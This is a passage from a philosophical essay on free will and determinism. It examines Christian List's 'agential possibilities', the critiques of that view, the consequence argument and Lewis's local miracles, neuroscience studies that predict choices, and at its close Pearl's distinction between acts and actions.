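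Both sides of the dispute over MacKay have come close to accepting this. Fink, who is also a compatibilist, calls "unpredictable" a "very poor reconstruction" of "free". *Mind, Body, and the Philosophical Theology of Donald M. MacKay* reports that MacKay himself wrote in 1953 that unpredictability was less important than other criteria for responsibility. The box is more useful as an argument against fatalism. Osmo's book comes true whatever he does, but determinism doesn't imply that such a book could exist, because a completely deterministic machine can receive a prediction of its next action and then do something else.

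### Predicting choices from the brain

Neuroscientists can predict some choices, but not very well. In an experiment by Soon and colleagues (2008), people lay in a brain scanner and pressed a button with their left or right hand whenever they felt like it. They also reported when they had decided. From brain activity up to ten seconds before that moment, the researchers could predict which hand a person would use with about 60% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. In 2013 the same group reported similar accuracy, about four seconds ahead, for choices between adding and subtracting two numbers.

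Fried and colleagues (2011) did better by recording from single neurons in epilepsy patients who already had electrodes in their brains. About 0.7 seconds before the patients said they had felt the urge to move, the researchers could distinguish the run-up to the movement from an earlier period of rest with more than 80% accuracy. Guessing would again be right half the time. This doesn't mean they could tell which of two options someone would choose.

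These results don't show that a scanner could predict Ada's answer. Her friend relies on fifteen years of watching what she cares about, whereas the people in the scanner had no reason to prefer one hand to the other. Some of the scanner's advantage might also come from simple habits. If someone tends to alternate hands, anyone who saw her last press could predict her next one better than chance. The lead times depend on people's reports of when they decided, which are not very reliable. Banks and Isham (2009) found that playing a tone *after* a button press changed when people said they had intended to press. That kind of error could matter for a lead of 0.7 seconds but could hardly explain a lead of ten seconds.

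The forecasters in these studies were also silent observers of the kind MacKay described. Schultze-Kraft and colleagues (2016) came closer to announcing a forecast. When their computer detected brain signals that usually come before a movement, it switched on a red light, the signal for participants to stop. Participants could still cancel the movement if the light came on more than about 0.2 seconds before it would have started. So the early brain signals did not make the movement inevitable, though a deterministic brain could also respond to a red light.

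Nahmias, Shepard and Reuter (2014), in *It's OK if 'my brain made me do it'*, described future technology that could perfectly predict everything a person decides from earlier activity in her brain. Most participants still thought she had free will, unless the technology also allowed someone to manipulate her decisions. Nahmias and Thompson, in *A Naturalistic Vision of Free Will*, tested a scenario based on one by the writer Sam Harris, in which neuroscientists use a brain scanner to learn what people will decide before they know it themselves. Most participants found this consistent with free will, although Harris had expected most people to find it inconsistent.

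These findings seem to conflict with those of Deery and colleagues. The wording may explain the difference, since the training in Deery's studies made determinism sound like a restriction on the person, whereas a scanner could be right about Ada simply because it detects her making up her mind. But participants in the prediction studies may also not have taken the word "perfect" seriously, and imagined that the person could still surprise the neuroscientists at the last moment. In that case, we would learn little from their answers about whether people think free will is compatible with determinism.

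The exception for manipulation makes sense in either case. Suppose Ada were so suggestible that she would do whatever her friend predicted, as in the third row of the table. He could make her accept or decline by predicting that she would. He would always be right, and she would have good reason to object, because he would be choosing for her. An equally accurate friend who kept his forecasts to himself would have no such control over her.

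## How can an act be physically determined and still open to the agent?

A silent forecaster does not reduce Ada's options, but determinism, which may explain his success, seems to. If determinism is true, the complete physical state of the world at four o'clock allows only one answer at six. If that answer is yes, it seems that Ada cannot decline, whether or not anybody knows this.

List thinks the last step needs an extra premise. Determinism implies that only one future is physically possible. To conclude that only one act is possible for Ada, an incompatibilist must also assume that when only one future is physically possible, only one act is possible for the agent. List calls this the linking assumption and tries to show it is false.

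He makes this harder for himself by rejecting the conditional and dispositional readings of "she could have done otherwise", which determinism doesn't threaten. Apart from cases like the pianist who freezes at her audition, he has a logical argument against both readings, adapted from Keith Lehrer. Consider two claims about Danielle, who can't bring herself to want the blond puppy:

1. Danielle does not try to pick up the blond puppy.
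2. If Danielle does not try to pick up the blond puppy, she cannot pick it up.

Together they imply that she cannot pick it up, but not that she would fail if she tried or that she lacks the disposition to succeed when she tries. So "she can pick it up" doesn't mean the same as either the conditional or the dispositional claim. That leaves the modal reading, and List has to say what kind of possibility it involves.

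### Physical and agential histories

List defines what is possible at a time with the notation from his definition of determinism, in which *h*ₜ is the part of a history *h* up to time *t*. A history *h*′ is accessible from *h* at *t* if and only if

*h*′ₜ = *h*ₜ.

The histories accessible from *h* at *t* are the same as *h* up to *t* and may differ afterwards. Something is possible in *h* at *t* if it happens in at least one of them. Under determinism, the only history accessible from *h* is *h* itself, so only what happens in *h* is possible.

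These definitions don't fix how detailed a state has to be. A physical state includes everything that fundamental physics describes. An agential state includes only what a theory of agents would mention, such as Ada's beliefs, her desires and the offer she has received. List connects the two levels with a function σ, which assigns exactly one agential state σ(*s*) to each physical state *s*. This gives him two principles:

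- **Supervenience.** The agential state cannot differ unless the physical state differs too.
- **Multiple realizability.** Several physical states can give rise to the same agential state. If one molecule in Ada's kitchen were a millimetre to the left, she would still have the same beliefs and desires.

Applying σ at every moment turns a physical history *h* into an agential history *H*. As before, *H*′ is accessible from *H* at *t* if and only if *H*′ₜ = *H*ₜ. An act is agentially possible for Ada if she performs it in at least one accessible agential history.

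A tiny world with four physical states and two moments shows how the two kinds of possibility can differ. Its laws permit only two histories, one in each row of this table.

| Physical state at four | Agential state at four | Physical state at six | Agential state at six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ada is undecided | 3 | Ada has accepted |
| 2 | Ada is undecided | 4 | Ada has declined |

Suppose the world is in state 1 at four o'clock. At the physical level, only the first history is accessible, because the second already differs from it, and in the first history Ada accepts. At the agential level, both histories begin with Ada undecided, so each is accessible from the other. Accepting and declining are therefore both agentially possible for her, although only accepting is physically possible.

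The linking assumption is therefore false in this world. But this result depends on how σ groups the physical states. If Ada secretly hoped to leave in state 1 and to stay in state 2, a theory of agents would put the two states in different groups, and there would be no fork at either level. The model proves that physical determinism is consistent with indeterminism at the agential level, but not that real people face such forks.

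Agential possibility handles Danielle's case better than the conditional reading does. Her fear is part of her agential state, so if it is as strong as the example requires, she leaves the blond puppy alone in every agential history that continues from that state. The account therefore correctly implies that she cannot pick the puppy up.

In other cases the definition is too broad. It implies that Ada could open a stranger's safe by guessing the combination, because her beliefs, desires and surroundings are consistent with a lucky guess. Few people would say that she is able to open it. List acknowledges that an outcome can be agentially possible without being under the agent's control. He mentions David Storrs-Fox's suggestion to add the condition that the agent would succeed if she tried. That condition is compatible with determinism, so List could accept it and keep the rest of his theory.

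List credits earlier philosophers with versions of the idea. Anthony Kenny argued in *Freewill and Responsibility* (1978) that determinism at the physiological level does not rule out freedom at the psychological level. List admires this view but thinks Kenny never worked out how possibilities at the two levels are related. Kenny also relied on a conditional when he wrote that his present state, whatever it was, did not make him unable to strangle a kitten if he wanted to.

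Christopher Taylor and Daniel Dennett came closer to List's modal reading. They proposed that when we ask whether someone could have acted differently, we should consider possible worlds that differ slightly from the actual one, as well as those exactly like it up to the moment of action. List worries that this is "somewhat ad hoc". His own theory supplies a rule, which allows any physical difference that leaves the agential history unchanged.

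### Why should the agential description count?

An incompatibilist could accept the model and reply that the agential description merely leaves out the facts that settle Ada's answer. List's second argument is meant to show that this description is nevertheless the right one for questions about what people can do. It has three premises:

1. The best guide to what exists in any domain is the best scientific theory of that domain. We believe in electrons and magnetic fields because physicists need them.
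2. Beliefs and desires supervene on physical states but are distinct from them, and scientists cannot explain human behaviour without them.
3. The best theories of behaviour treat people as able to choose between several acts.

In *Agential possibilities*, List (2023) defends the third premise with everyday examples. To explain why a taxi driver goes to the address her passenger gave, we suppose that she could have driven somewhere else and had reasons not to. Such explanations are contrastive, meaning that they give the reason someone did one thing *rather than* another. List thinks they would be empty if the person could have done only one thing. He concludes that each level of science has its own notion of possibility, and that it makes no sense to ask whether the world is deterministic without specifying a level.

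List argues that if being indispensable to a good theory is a reason to believe in electrons, it is also a reason to believe in these alternatives rather than treat them as useful fictions. This is a fair argument, but explaining the taxi driver's action may require a weaker assumption than he supposes. The explanation has to assume that she would have driven elsewhere if she had preferred to, but it doesn't obviously have to assume that she could have done so with exactly the beliefs and preferences she had.

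List can point to theories that allow for weakness of will, in which people sometimes choose against their own preferences. In these theories, a person's beliefs and preferences leave her choice open. That supports the stronger kind of alternative, unless the choice is open only because the theories are unfinished.

Wright (2022), in *Compatibilist Libertarianism*, grants that scientists need List's alternatives but doubts that these are the alternatives moral responsibility requires. Explaining a practice is different from justifying it. An anthropologist can explain an ancient ritual by citing what the worshippers believed, without supposing that their gods existed. Likewise, economists could explain how people choose, and even how they blame each other, without showing that anyone deserves blame.

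List answered in correspondence that responsibility is an agential notion, so we should assess claims about it at the agential level. Wright agrees that it belongs there, but says that people's ordinary idea of responsibility might still require an act that nothing determines, not even physical causes. He doesn't claim to have shown that it does, so he points out a gap in List's argument without refuting its conclusion.

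### Is the openness only ignorance?

A physicist who knows that the world is in state 1 knows which answer Ada will give. Her alternatives might then seem to exist only for people who lack that information. Gebharter (2020) tries to prove this with a probabilistic model in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon?*.

His model has three physical histories, with probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. None of them branches. At the second of three moments, the last two histories put the agent in the same agential state, but they lead to different agential states at the third moment. Given her agential state at the second moment, the probabilities of the two outcomes are

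0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.5) = 0.375 and 0.5 ÷ (0.3 + 0.5) = 0.625.

So far the model has the kind of fork List describes. But Gebharter argues that the initial probabilities can represent only what the agent doesn't know. If determinism is true, the world starts in one particular physical state, and that state should have a probability of 1. Whichever of the three states we choose, only one agential history is left. Gebharter concludes that List has explained how people could feel free in a deterministic world, but not how they could be free.

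However, the change that removes the fork also removes one of List's assumptions from the model. Gebharter represents multiple realizability by requiring that, for at least one physical state and one agential state,

0 < P(physical state | agential state) < 1.

If a single physical history has a probability of 1, every probability in the model is either 0 or 1, so this requirement fails. Gebharter could reply that several physical states *could* realise the agent's state even though only one does. But List can likewise say that several acts could follow from that state even though only one will.

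Galeazzi and Rendsvig (2022), in *On the Foundations of the Problem of Free Will*, ask what Ada's agential state represents. If it represents the physical states she can't tell apart, her freedom is an illusion produced by ignorance. If it represents what she can really bring about, she seems unable to bring about a refusal. To refuse from state 1, she would have to make it lead to state 4, which the laws forbid, or somehow move the world into state 2.

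They also offer a formal test, "actual macro-level indeterminism", which a world passes if two different agential histories are both actual and agree up to some time. But they assume that exactly one agential state is actual at each moment, so only one agential history is ever actual, even in a world where atoms decay by chance. Since no world could pass the test, failing it shows nothing about determinism.

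Their informal question is harder to answer. List can reply that the physical states fitting the description "Ada is undecided" don't depend on what anybody knows. Peck (2018), in *A Critique of Compatibilist-Libertarianism*, reports a similar reply by List and Marcus Pivato. People may have adopted the coarser description because the physical one is unmanageable, but what is possible *given* that description is objective.

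This shows that the openness is more than ignorance. But List still has to accept that Ada can't reach a refusal from the actual physical state. He must therefore say that being able to decline doesn't require a refusal to be reachable from that state, and a fork can be objective without giving her the ability to decline.

Galeazzi and Rendsvig conclude that neither compatibilism nor incompatibilism currently has a sound basis. They argue that we can't tell whether claims in the language of physics conflict with claims in the language of agents, because nobody can translate between the two. They compare this to asking whether a Danish sentence contradicts an Italian one when we have no dictionary. This seems too pessimistic, because we can translate some claims. For example, if all the atoms of Ada's body are in London, then Ada is in London.

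### The atomic slit

Wright builds an argument on facts of this kind. Suppose you live in London and wonder on Friday night whether to visit a friend in Manchester the next day. You have the money and the time, but you stay at home. If determinism is true, the atoms of your body could not have been in Manchester on Saturday, so your body could not have been there, and therefore you could not have gone.

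List would reject the step from the atoms to the body, because it moves from physical to agential possibility. Wright defends that step with a simpler case. A deterministic machine fires atoms one at a time at a narrow slit. A red light comes on if the atom passes through, and a green light if it hits the surrounding surface. Nobody watching can see any difference between the firings beforehand, so on List's definitions either light is possible each time.

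If the scientists add a detector that measures each atom's velocity after its release, then after many trials they can tell from the reading which light will come on. Once they know that an atom will pass through the slit, Wright says, it makes no sense to insist that the green light could come on this time. He thinks information about Ada's atoms would likewise correct claims about what she can do.

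The detector weakens Wright's example because the scientists can see its reading. Machines displaying different readings are in different large-scale states, so once the reading appears, List's own definitions imply that only one light is possible. Without the detector, if the red light comes on and we then reason that this atom, on its actual path, could not have missed the slit, List still has to say that the green light was possible.

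He can defend that verdict with the linguist Angelika Kratzer's theory that "can" always means "can in view of certain facts", which speakers often leave unstated. A traveller can get from London to Paris by plane or train in view of the available transport, but perhaps only by bus in view of her budget. Similarly, the green light could have come on in view of how the machine looked before the firing, but not in view of the atom's path.

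List argues that when we say Brutus could have chosen not to murder Caesar, we mean that he could have in view of his capacities as an agent, not in view of the whole physical history of the world. This is plausible for ordinary conversation but, as Wright notes, Kratzer's theory doesn't specify which facts matter for free will. Someone who learns that physics fixed what Brutus would do can ask whether he could have done otherwise in view of that fact without misunderstanding the word "could".

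### Is it only a hypothetical possibility?

List is looking for a possibility that doesn't depend on supposing that Ada's wants or the laws were different. Peck argues that List fails to provide one.

Peck proposes describing the world by pairs of states, one physical and one agential, and asking what can happen given both. Extra information can rule out a possibility, but it can't make something necessary stop being necessary. In the four-state world, a refusal is possible given only that Ada is undecided. Once we add that the world is in state 1, the only pair that can follow is state 3 with Ada accepting. For Ada to refuse, we have to suppose that the physical state at four was different.

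Under determinism, no two permitted histories start from the same physical state. So in any permitted history where Ada declines, the distant past must also differ from the actual past in at least some physical detail, even if nobody could have noticed it.

Peck is right about this, and it is awkward for List. When List rejects the conditional reading, he quotes the philosopher Susan Hurley, who says that the ability to do otherwise requires an outright possibility "holding all else constant". But List's own theory holds constant only the facts included in a theory of agents.

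Even so, List's possibility is less hypothetical than the conditional one. On the conditional reading, we imagine Ada choosing differently, perhaps because she wants something different, and ask what would follow. List's reading allows her to decline even with exactly the same beliefs, desires and surroundings up to the moment of choice, which is much closer to her own thought at four o'clock.

Peck grants that List's best reply is to insist that only the agential level matters to free will, but says List would need an argument that physics is irrelevant, since Ada's decision affects where the particles of her body will be next month. This shows that her choices have physical effects, but not yet that her abilities depend on every physical detail, which an incompatibilist must establish. The best-known attempt to show this dependence is the consequence argument.

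### What would refute List?

List says he would have to give up his view if psychology turned out to be deterministic, which he thinks is unlikely. Ada's agential history would then allow only one answer, and she could not do otherwise even in his sense. Psychology could turn out to be deterministic even if nobody ever reduced it to physics.

Reducing psychology to physics would not automatically refute him. Even if scientists could translate every psychological description into physical terms, the psychological descriptions could still contain forks. The forks would be lost only if the new physics led scientists to stop using such descriptions altogether.

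On List's view, psychological determinism would threaten freedom but physical determinism does not, and he counts this in the view's favour. Courts and ordinary people already hold someone less responsible if her psychology left her only one possible act. He thinks that if physicists announced that the universe is deterministic, we would treat this as an interesting development in physics and would not release all murderers from prison.

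But the view makes Ada's freedom depend on which states a theory of agents distinguishes. If psychologists discovered the secret hope that distinguishes state 1 from state 2, they would have to say that she could not have declined. List could reply that they had discovered a fact about her that was there all along, just as physicists discover particles.

Discoveries that fall short of determinism create a different difficulty. Suppose better theories gradually lower the probability of Ada declining from 40% to one in a thousand. On List's definition, she can still do otherwise until declining becomes impossible. But a small remaining chance seems unlikely to matter that much, as with the nudist whose phobia keeps him dressed.

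### Does a fork make the choice random?

If Ada's agential state is compatible with both answers, nothing about her as an agent determines which she will give, and her answer may look like a fluke. List himself raises this problem for libertarians who rely on quantum physics. He says that if a random event in her brain decided her answer, it would be hard to see how she controlled it. For the choice to be free, she herself must be able to choose between the answers.

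List answers the same charge with a distinction from "Two Intuitions about Free Will", an essay he wrote with Wlodek Rabinowicz, between what is possible for an agent and what is rational for her, or what she endorses. When Martin Luther refused to withdraw his criticism of the Church, he supposedly said, "Here I stand; I can do no other." According to List, withdrawing the criticism was agentially possible for Luther, but only refusing fitted his convictions. His refusal was therefore not a fluke, although his earlier agential history did not make it inevitable.

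Decision theorists make a similar distinction when they call only some of an agent's available acts rational. List accepts that people often cannot act otherwise *with endorsement*. He considers this the correct result, since Luther could not have recanted and remained true to his beliefs.

This answer works well for Luther, but Ada might fully endorse either accepting or declining. In that case her values don't explain why she accepts rather than declines, though List expects explanations of behaviour to cover this kind of contrast. Peck compares two worlds with the same agential history up to her choice. Ada accepts in one and declines in the other, and the only earlier difference between the worlds is physical. That physical difference, rather than Ada, then seems to explain which answer she gives.

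Peck's comparison leaves out what happens between four and six. In state 1, Ada might remember at half past five how bored she has been at work. In state 2, she might remember how her sister looked after her when she was ill. Each memory gives her a reason, and she answers for that reason, so her answer is not a fluke, even though nothing at the agential level explains why one memory came first.

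But this moves the fork to the moment when the memory comes to her, and she doesn't choose which one comes. List can reply that there is another fork when she answers, because she could still act against her judgement, as weak-willed people do. That alternative is real on his theory, but it is hard to see how it gives her more control over what she does.

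## Do the fixed past and the fixed laws rule out acting otherwise?

Ada has no say in what the world was like a million years ago or in what the laws of nature are. If determinism is true, the two together imply that she accepts the job at six. It seems to follow that she has no say in whether she accepts it. Philosophers call this the consequence argument, and its best-known version is in Peter van Inwagen's *An Essay on Free Will*. If it is sound, it gives incompatibilists the reason they needed, against List, to think that Ada's abilities depend on the whole physical state of the world.

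Van Inwagen's most widely discussed version uses an operator, N. *Np* means that *p* is true and that no one has, or ever had, any choice about whether *p*. The operator has two rules:

- **Alpha.** If *p* is logically necessary, then *Np*.
- **Beta.** If *Np* and N(*p* → *q*), then *Nq*.

The arrow means "if … then", and □ will stand for logical necessity. Let *P* describe the complete state of the world a million years ago, *L* the laws of nature, and *A* Ada's acceptance at six. Cyr and Gilley (2025), in *No Easy Compatibilism*, set out the argument in seven steps:

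1. □((*P* & *L*) → *A*). This follows from determinism.
2. □(*P* → (*L* → *A*)). This rearranges step 1.
3. N(*P* → (*L* → *A*)), by Alpha.
4. N*P*. The past is fixed.
5. N(*L* → *A*), by Beta from 3 and 4.
6. N*L*. The laws are fixed.
7. N*A*, by Beta from 5 and 6.

Any other true description of something a person does could replace *A*, so if the argument works, determinism leaves nobody with a choice about anything.

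In 1996 Thomas McKay and David Johnson found a counterexample to Beta, even though the principle looks obvious. If nobody has a choice about whether a storm comes tonight, or about whether a storm would keep Ada's flight on the ground, it seems to follow that nobody has a choice about whether the flight stays on the ground. But Alpha and Beta together imply that if *Np* and *Nq*, then N(*p* & *q*), and this fails in some cases. Suppose Ada has a fair coin that she could toss but doesn't. She has no choice about the fact that it doesn't land heads, because she can't make a fair coin land heads. For the same reason, she has no choice about the fact that it doesn't land tails. Yet she does have a choice about whether it lands neither way, since she could toss it.

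Van Inwagen revised the argument in response. One repair is to read *Np* more strictly, as saying that *p* is true in every situation anyone could have brought about. *N* then no longer applies to "The coin does not land heads", because the coin might have landed heads if Ada had tossed it. *A timid response to the consequence argument* (2023) objects more generally that the examples offered in support of the inference principle either beg the question or fail to support it. The storm example illustrates the problem, because nobody's decision comes between the storm and the grounded flight, whereas Ada's deliberation comes between the distant past and her answer. Even so, most compatibilists who want to keep the ability to do otherwise attack step 4 or step 6.

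### Lewis on being able to break a law

David Lewis replied in "Are We Free to Break the Laws?" (1981). Suppose Ada accepts but could have declined. If she had declined, either *P* or *L* would have been false. Lewis thought that the distant past would have been the same, but that a tiny "miracle", an event contrary to the actual laws, would have happened shortly before six. For example, a few neurons might have fired at half past five and reminded her of her sister. Everything after that would have followed the laws. Cyr and Gilley point out that the past would then have been slightly different too, because the miracle would have come before the act.

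Lewis seems to have given Ada the power to break laws of nature. *Lewis on what we can do* (Pruss, 2010) quotes part of his answer, which distinguishes a weak and a strong sense of being able to make a proposition false. Ada can do this in the weak sense if there is something she can do and the proposition would be false if she did it. The strong sense also requires that her act, or something it caused, would make the proposition false. Someone who could throw a stone faster than light could break a law in the strong sense. Ada can break one only in the weak sense, because the miracle would have caused her refusal and not the other way round.

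If N concerns the weak sense, Lewis rejects step 6. If it concerns the strong sense, he can accept step 6, but then Beta fails at step 7. In the strong sense, Ada can't make *L* false. She can't make *L* → *A* false either, because *L* would have been false if she had declined, and logicians count a conditional with a false first part as true. But she could have made *A* false by declining.

Pruss identifies the principle that Lewis has to deny: if I can do *X*, and *Y* would be the case if I did *X*, then I can make *Y* happen. Without some restriction, the principle is false anyway, because Ada can close her window, and it would still be raining if she did, but she can't make it rain. An incompatibilist could restrict the principle to things that are not already the case, which would make it harder to deny.

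Lewis also has to explain why nobody can break a law in the strong sense. He thought laws are the best summary of what happens, so they don't force anything to happen. Beebee (2018), in *Lewis’s response to the Consequence Argument revisited*, agrees with him that acting freely in a deterministic world doesn't require the ability to perform miracles. But she argues that, given his view of laws, he can't rule out that people have this ability. She recommends a broadly conditional account of abilities, on which Ada can't throw a stone faster than light because she would fail if she tried. This account solves Lewis's problem but brings back the difficulty about Danielle and the blond puppy.

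### List's charge of a category mistake

List (2019), in *What's wrong with the consequence argument*, objects to how the argument is framed. *P* and *L* belong to physics, whereas N is about choice and belongs to a theory of agents. He thinks applying N to *P* and *L* is a category mistake because it confuses the two levels.

Birch (2020), in *Free Will and the Cross-Level Consequence Argument*, describes the two versions of the argument that List thinks are left once we separate the physical and agential levels. The purely physical version shows that only one physical future is possible, but its conclusion isn't about what Ada can do. The purely agential version would need laws that fix her answer given only the earlier facts about agents, and there are probably no such laws.

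But people combine the levels all the time without talking nonsense. Birch gives the example of someone saying she can try to stop a virus spreading but can't stop it mutating. Cyr and Gilley point out that a person may have a choice about whether there is an electron in the collider at CERN, if she put it there by pressing a button. These examples refute the charge of a category mistake. If a physicist can have a choice about where an electron is now, it makes sense to say that she has none about where it was a million years ago. List could still argue that such facts don't limit what is possible for Ada, but he would then be rejecting a premise or a principle rather than the argument's framing.

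### Birch's cross-level argument

Birch also objects to List's definition of agential accessibility, which requires only a shared agential past. Incompatibilists think that the *physical* past also limits what Ada can do, and the definition excludes their view from the start. Birch concludes that List's model represents compatibilism but can't support it. He is right about the definition, so List must rely on his separate argument that the sciences of human behaviour need agential possibilities.

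Birch leaves agential accessibility undefined and adds to List's model. A world is now a pair (*h*, *H*) of a physical history and an agential history. Some pairs don't match, so he uses Ψ for the statement that the agential history is the one that List's mapping σ assigns to the physical history. List can hardly object to these pairs, because he needs them to state that agential facts supervene on physical ones. Two bridging principles then connect the levels:

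1. A world (*h*′, *H*′) is agentially accessible from (*h*, *H*) at time *t* if and only if *H*′ is agentially accessible from *H* at *t* and *h*′ is physically accessible from *h* at *t*.
2. A statement of any kind, physical, agential or mixed, is agentially possible in a world at *t* if and only if it is true in some world agentially accessible from there at *t*.

Birch can now define N precisely. *Np* holds in a world at *t* if and only if not-*p* is not agentially possible there at *t*, which means that *p* is true in every accessible world. Beta is then valid, because if *p* and *p* → *q* are both true in every accessible world, so is *q*. The coin is no longer a problem, because if Ada can toss it, it lands heads in some accessible world, so N doesn't apply to "the coin does not land heads".

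With *P* now standing for the initial physical state of the universe, the argument runs:

1. □((*P* & *L* & Ψ) → *A*). This follows from determinism and supervenience.
2. □(*P* → (*L* → (Ψ → *A*))), by rearranging step 1.
3. N(*P* → (*L* → (Ψ → *A*))), by Alpha.
4. N*P*. Birch calls this premise Fixed Past.
5. N(*L* → (Ψ → *A*)), by Beta.
6. N*L*. This is Fixed Laws.
7. N(Ψ → *A*), by Beta.
8. NΨ. This is Fixed Mapping.
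9. N*A*, by Beta.

So Ada accepts in every world agentially accessible to her. Birch applies N at the moment of the act. Four o'clock is a better time to apply it, because Ada would give the same answer in all worlds with the same physical past up to and including six o'clock even if determinism were false, provided the mapping held.

The steps are valid, so a compatibilist who thinks Ada could have declined has to reject something.

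| What she rejects | What she then has to accept |
|---|---|
| Fixed Mapping | Ada could have declined even if every particle had done exactly what it does when she accepts |
| Fixed Laws | Ada could have done something that would have involved a breach of the actual laws |
| The first bridging principle, and with it Fixed Past | Ada could have declined, although the physical past would have been different if she had |

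List can't reject Fixed Mapping without abandoning the supervenience on which his theory depends. The premise may also be a problem for some of his opponents. *The supervenience argument* holds that the consequence argument has a sister argument based on supervenience, and that libertarians who rely on the consequence argument must therefore give up the view that free will involves nothing beyond what is physical or supervenes on the physical.

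Lewis would reject Fixed Laws, and he can do so while keeping both bridging principles. Birch's physical histories include some that break the actual laws, and physical accessibility requires only a shared past. A history that matches the actual one until four and contains a small miracle at half past five is therefore physically accessible. So, to answer Birch's question, someone can accept the bridging principles and still be a compatibilist.

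List has to reject the first bridging principle. In his four-state world, the only history in which Ada declines has a different physical state at four, so the principle excludes it. But the principle already implies Fixed Past, since it requires every accessible world to share the actual physical past. It therefore favours incompatibilists much as List's definition favours him. Birch allows that compatibilists can escape by denying the bridging principles, but expects many won't want to, because they accept that what is physically impossible is not agentially possible. List has never accepted that, so Birch's argument doesn't refute him, but it does show that he has to defend the claim that something physically impossible can be agentially possible.

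### Do the recent shortcuts avoid the old costs?

In *Free will, determinism, and chance*, List calls his view "compatibilist libertarianism" because it requires indeterminism at the agential level but allows determinism at the physical level. In *Supervenient fixity and agential possibilities*, Sekatskaya and Gebharter (2024) think "libertarianism" is the wrong word. They define Fixity as the claim that nobody can do anything such that, if she did it, the past or the laws would have been different. Since List has to reject Fixity, they classify him as a traditional compatibilist.

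They don't think this is a problem for List. Alfred Mele, like Peck, had objected that a physical detail rather than Ada settles her answer. List can answer this objection more easily if he, like traditional compatibilists, also considers worlds in which Ada's earlier thoughts were slightly different, because those thoughts can then explain why she declines.

Cyr and Gilley make a similar complaint about three recent theories, including List's. They call these theories "easy" compatibilisms because each is meant to remove the threat of determinism without giving up the fixed past or the fixed laws. They compare List's theory to a video game in which either of two strings of code could produce the current scene, and each string leads to a different next scene. A player who discovered which string was running would be right to think that only one next scene was possible. The comparison is less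 exact than they claim, because the code in their game fixes the next scene without any contribution from the player, whereas Ada's thinking is part of the physical process that leads to her answer.

Scott Sehon thinks that an act is free to the extent that a goal explains it. If Jane walks to a café to meet a friend, he explains her walk by her goal, and he denies that such explanations are causal. Since determinism is a thesis about causes, he concludes that it doesn't threaten freedom. But step 1 of the consequence argument contains no claim about causes or explanations. If *P* and *L* imply that Jane goes to the café, they imply it whether or not her goal explains it.

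Cyr and Gilley also use Mele's story of Norm, whose body Martians secretly control with rays so that it does whatever he intends. Norm's behaviour still has a purpose, so Sehon's theory counts it as free. Cyr and Gilley think Norm clearly can't do otherwise, given his intentions and the rays. The logical point is more convincing than this story, because the rays do for Norm roughly what nerves do for everyone else.

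The third theory is Ned Markosian's, on which a person can be a cause of her act in addition to the events that cause it. Cyr and Gilley reply that the past and the laws would then imply that she causes that act. They say compatibilists could make progress by finding a new, principled reason not to hold the past or the laws fixed.

### Why hold the whole past fixed?

In *Free Will and Modal Responsibility*, Knowles (2025) tries to supply such a reason. He first considers the obvious argument for holding the past fixed, which is that nobody can change it. But Ada wouldn't have to change the past to decline, because in the worlds where she declines, the past is different. She would have to change it only if we had already decided to hold the actual past fixed. Holding more facts fixed doesn't get us closer to what is "really" possible either. If we held the future fixed as well, only what does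 happen could happen, even if determinism were false.

Knowles concedes that when we ask what Ada can do, we mean what she can do in her actual situation. Anyone who leaves out part of that situation therefore needs to justify the omission, and not knowing the details isn't a good enough reason.

He thinks List's reason fails. Suppose a thief is looking at two pieces of shiny metal, one of them gold, and we ask which he could bend with his teeth. The metal's microscopic properties are relevant, so we can't ignore everything below the agential level. Theories of choice don't hold all the agential facts fixed either. To predict what Freddy will buy from an ice cream van, we first list the flavours on sale, and only then use his tastes to work out which he will choose.

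Knowles proposes to hold fixed everything outside the person's will, down to the last atom, and to leave her desires, values and character unspecified. On this proposal, Ada can decline if declining is consistent with everything held fixed, which is possible even if determinism is true.

He finds support in the way excuses work. Head office gave the manager no alternative to withdrawing Ada's offer, and this excuses him because anyone in his position, however decent, would have had to do the same. But if his "position" included his own desires and values, the manager would be saying only that anyone exactly like him would have done it, which would not excuse him.

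This is a better reason than List's for rejecting the first bridging principle, because it explains why some facts limit our options and others don't. But it requires a clear boundary around the will. Danielle's fear of blond dogs is in her mind, so to agree that she can't pick up the puppy, Knowles must say that the fear is outside her will. An incompatibilist can also accept his account of excuses and object that Ada is not the ultimate source of the desires and values he leaves out, but that objection doesn't depend on the consequence argument.

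### Menges on starting from blame

Like Strawson, Leonhard Menges begins with the ways people hold each other responsible. In *Free will, determinism, and the right levels of description* (2021), he argues that even if List is right about levels, List's argument does not affect the most plausible kind of incompatibilism. Menges imagines Afia, who wants a glass of water and, like Ada in the four-state world, could be in either of two physical states. She gets up, and from this we can work out which state she was in. Menges thinks it is then natural to say that she could have done only one thing, contrary to what she believed. There may be another sense in which she could have stayed put, but we need to know which sense matters for free will.

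Menges tests List's sense of "could have done otherwise" on two murderers. Charlie kills Afia because he wants to win the Nobel Prize before she does. Dadi, in a very similar world, does the same after the same thoughts and doubts. The only difference is that several physical states could have realised each of Charlie's mental states, while only one could have realised each of Dadi's. Charlie could therefore have done otherwise in List's sense, and Dadi could not. If that ability is necessary for responsibility, we may blame Charlie but not Dadi. Menges finds this implausible because the difference between them seems morally irrelevant.

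The example damages List's view, but a similar one is a problem for incompatibilists. Suppose Charlie's world is deterministic, and a third murderer has the same thoughts as Charlie in a world where a random event in his brain could have stopped him. It is no more obvious why that possibility should make him easier to blame. An incompatibilist can answer that only the third murderer had a real alternative, but she then has to explain why that kind of alternative matters morally, just as List has to explain why his does.

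Menges recommends that we first decide which response to wrongdoing we are asking about and what would make it fair or deserved. We can then ask what kind of control this requires, and only then whether people have it. This order seems right, because the formal arguments have left little else to dispute. Both sides can agree that Ada has one possible future if we hold the whole physical past and the laws fixed, and may have two if we hold only the agential facts fixed. They disagree about which of these matters to whether she is free.

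The answer may differ between responses to wrongdoing. Menges thinks it plausible that physical punishment requires more control than resentment does. If so, compatibilists could be right that the manager deserves Ada's resentment for breaking his promise out of spite, and incompatibilists could also be right that determinism would make it unjust to execute Kant's murderer.

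## How does an outside model represent a choice, and can it give different advice?

An economist can model Ada's decision without settling what she is able to do, but he has to treat the decision either as something her circumstances produce or as something he can set. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, who developed much of the mathematics of causal models, calls a decision an *act* when we see it from outside, as an effect of the person's beliefs, character and surroundings. He calls it an *action* when we see it as an option and ask what would follow from taking it. In *Simpson's Paradox, Actions, Decisions, and Free Will*, Pearl labels the act an "explained reaction" and the action a "decision".

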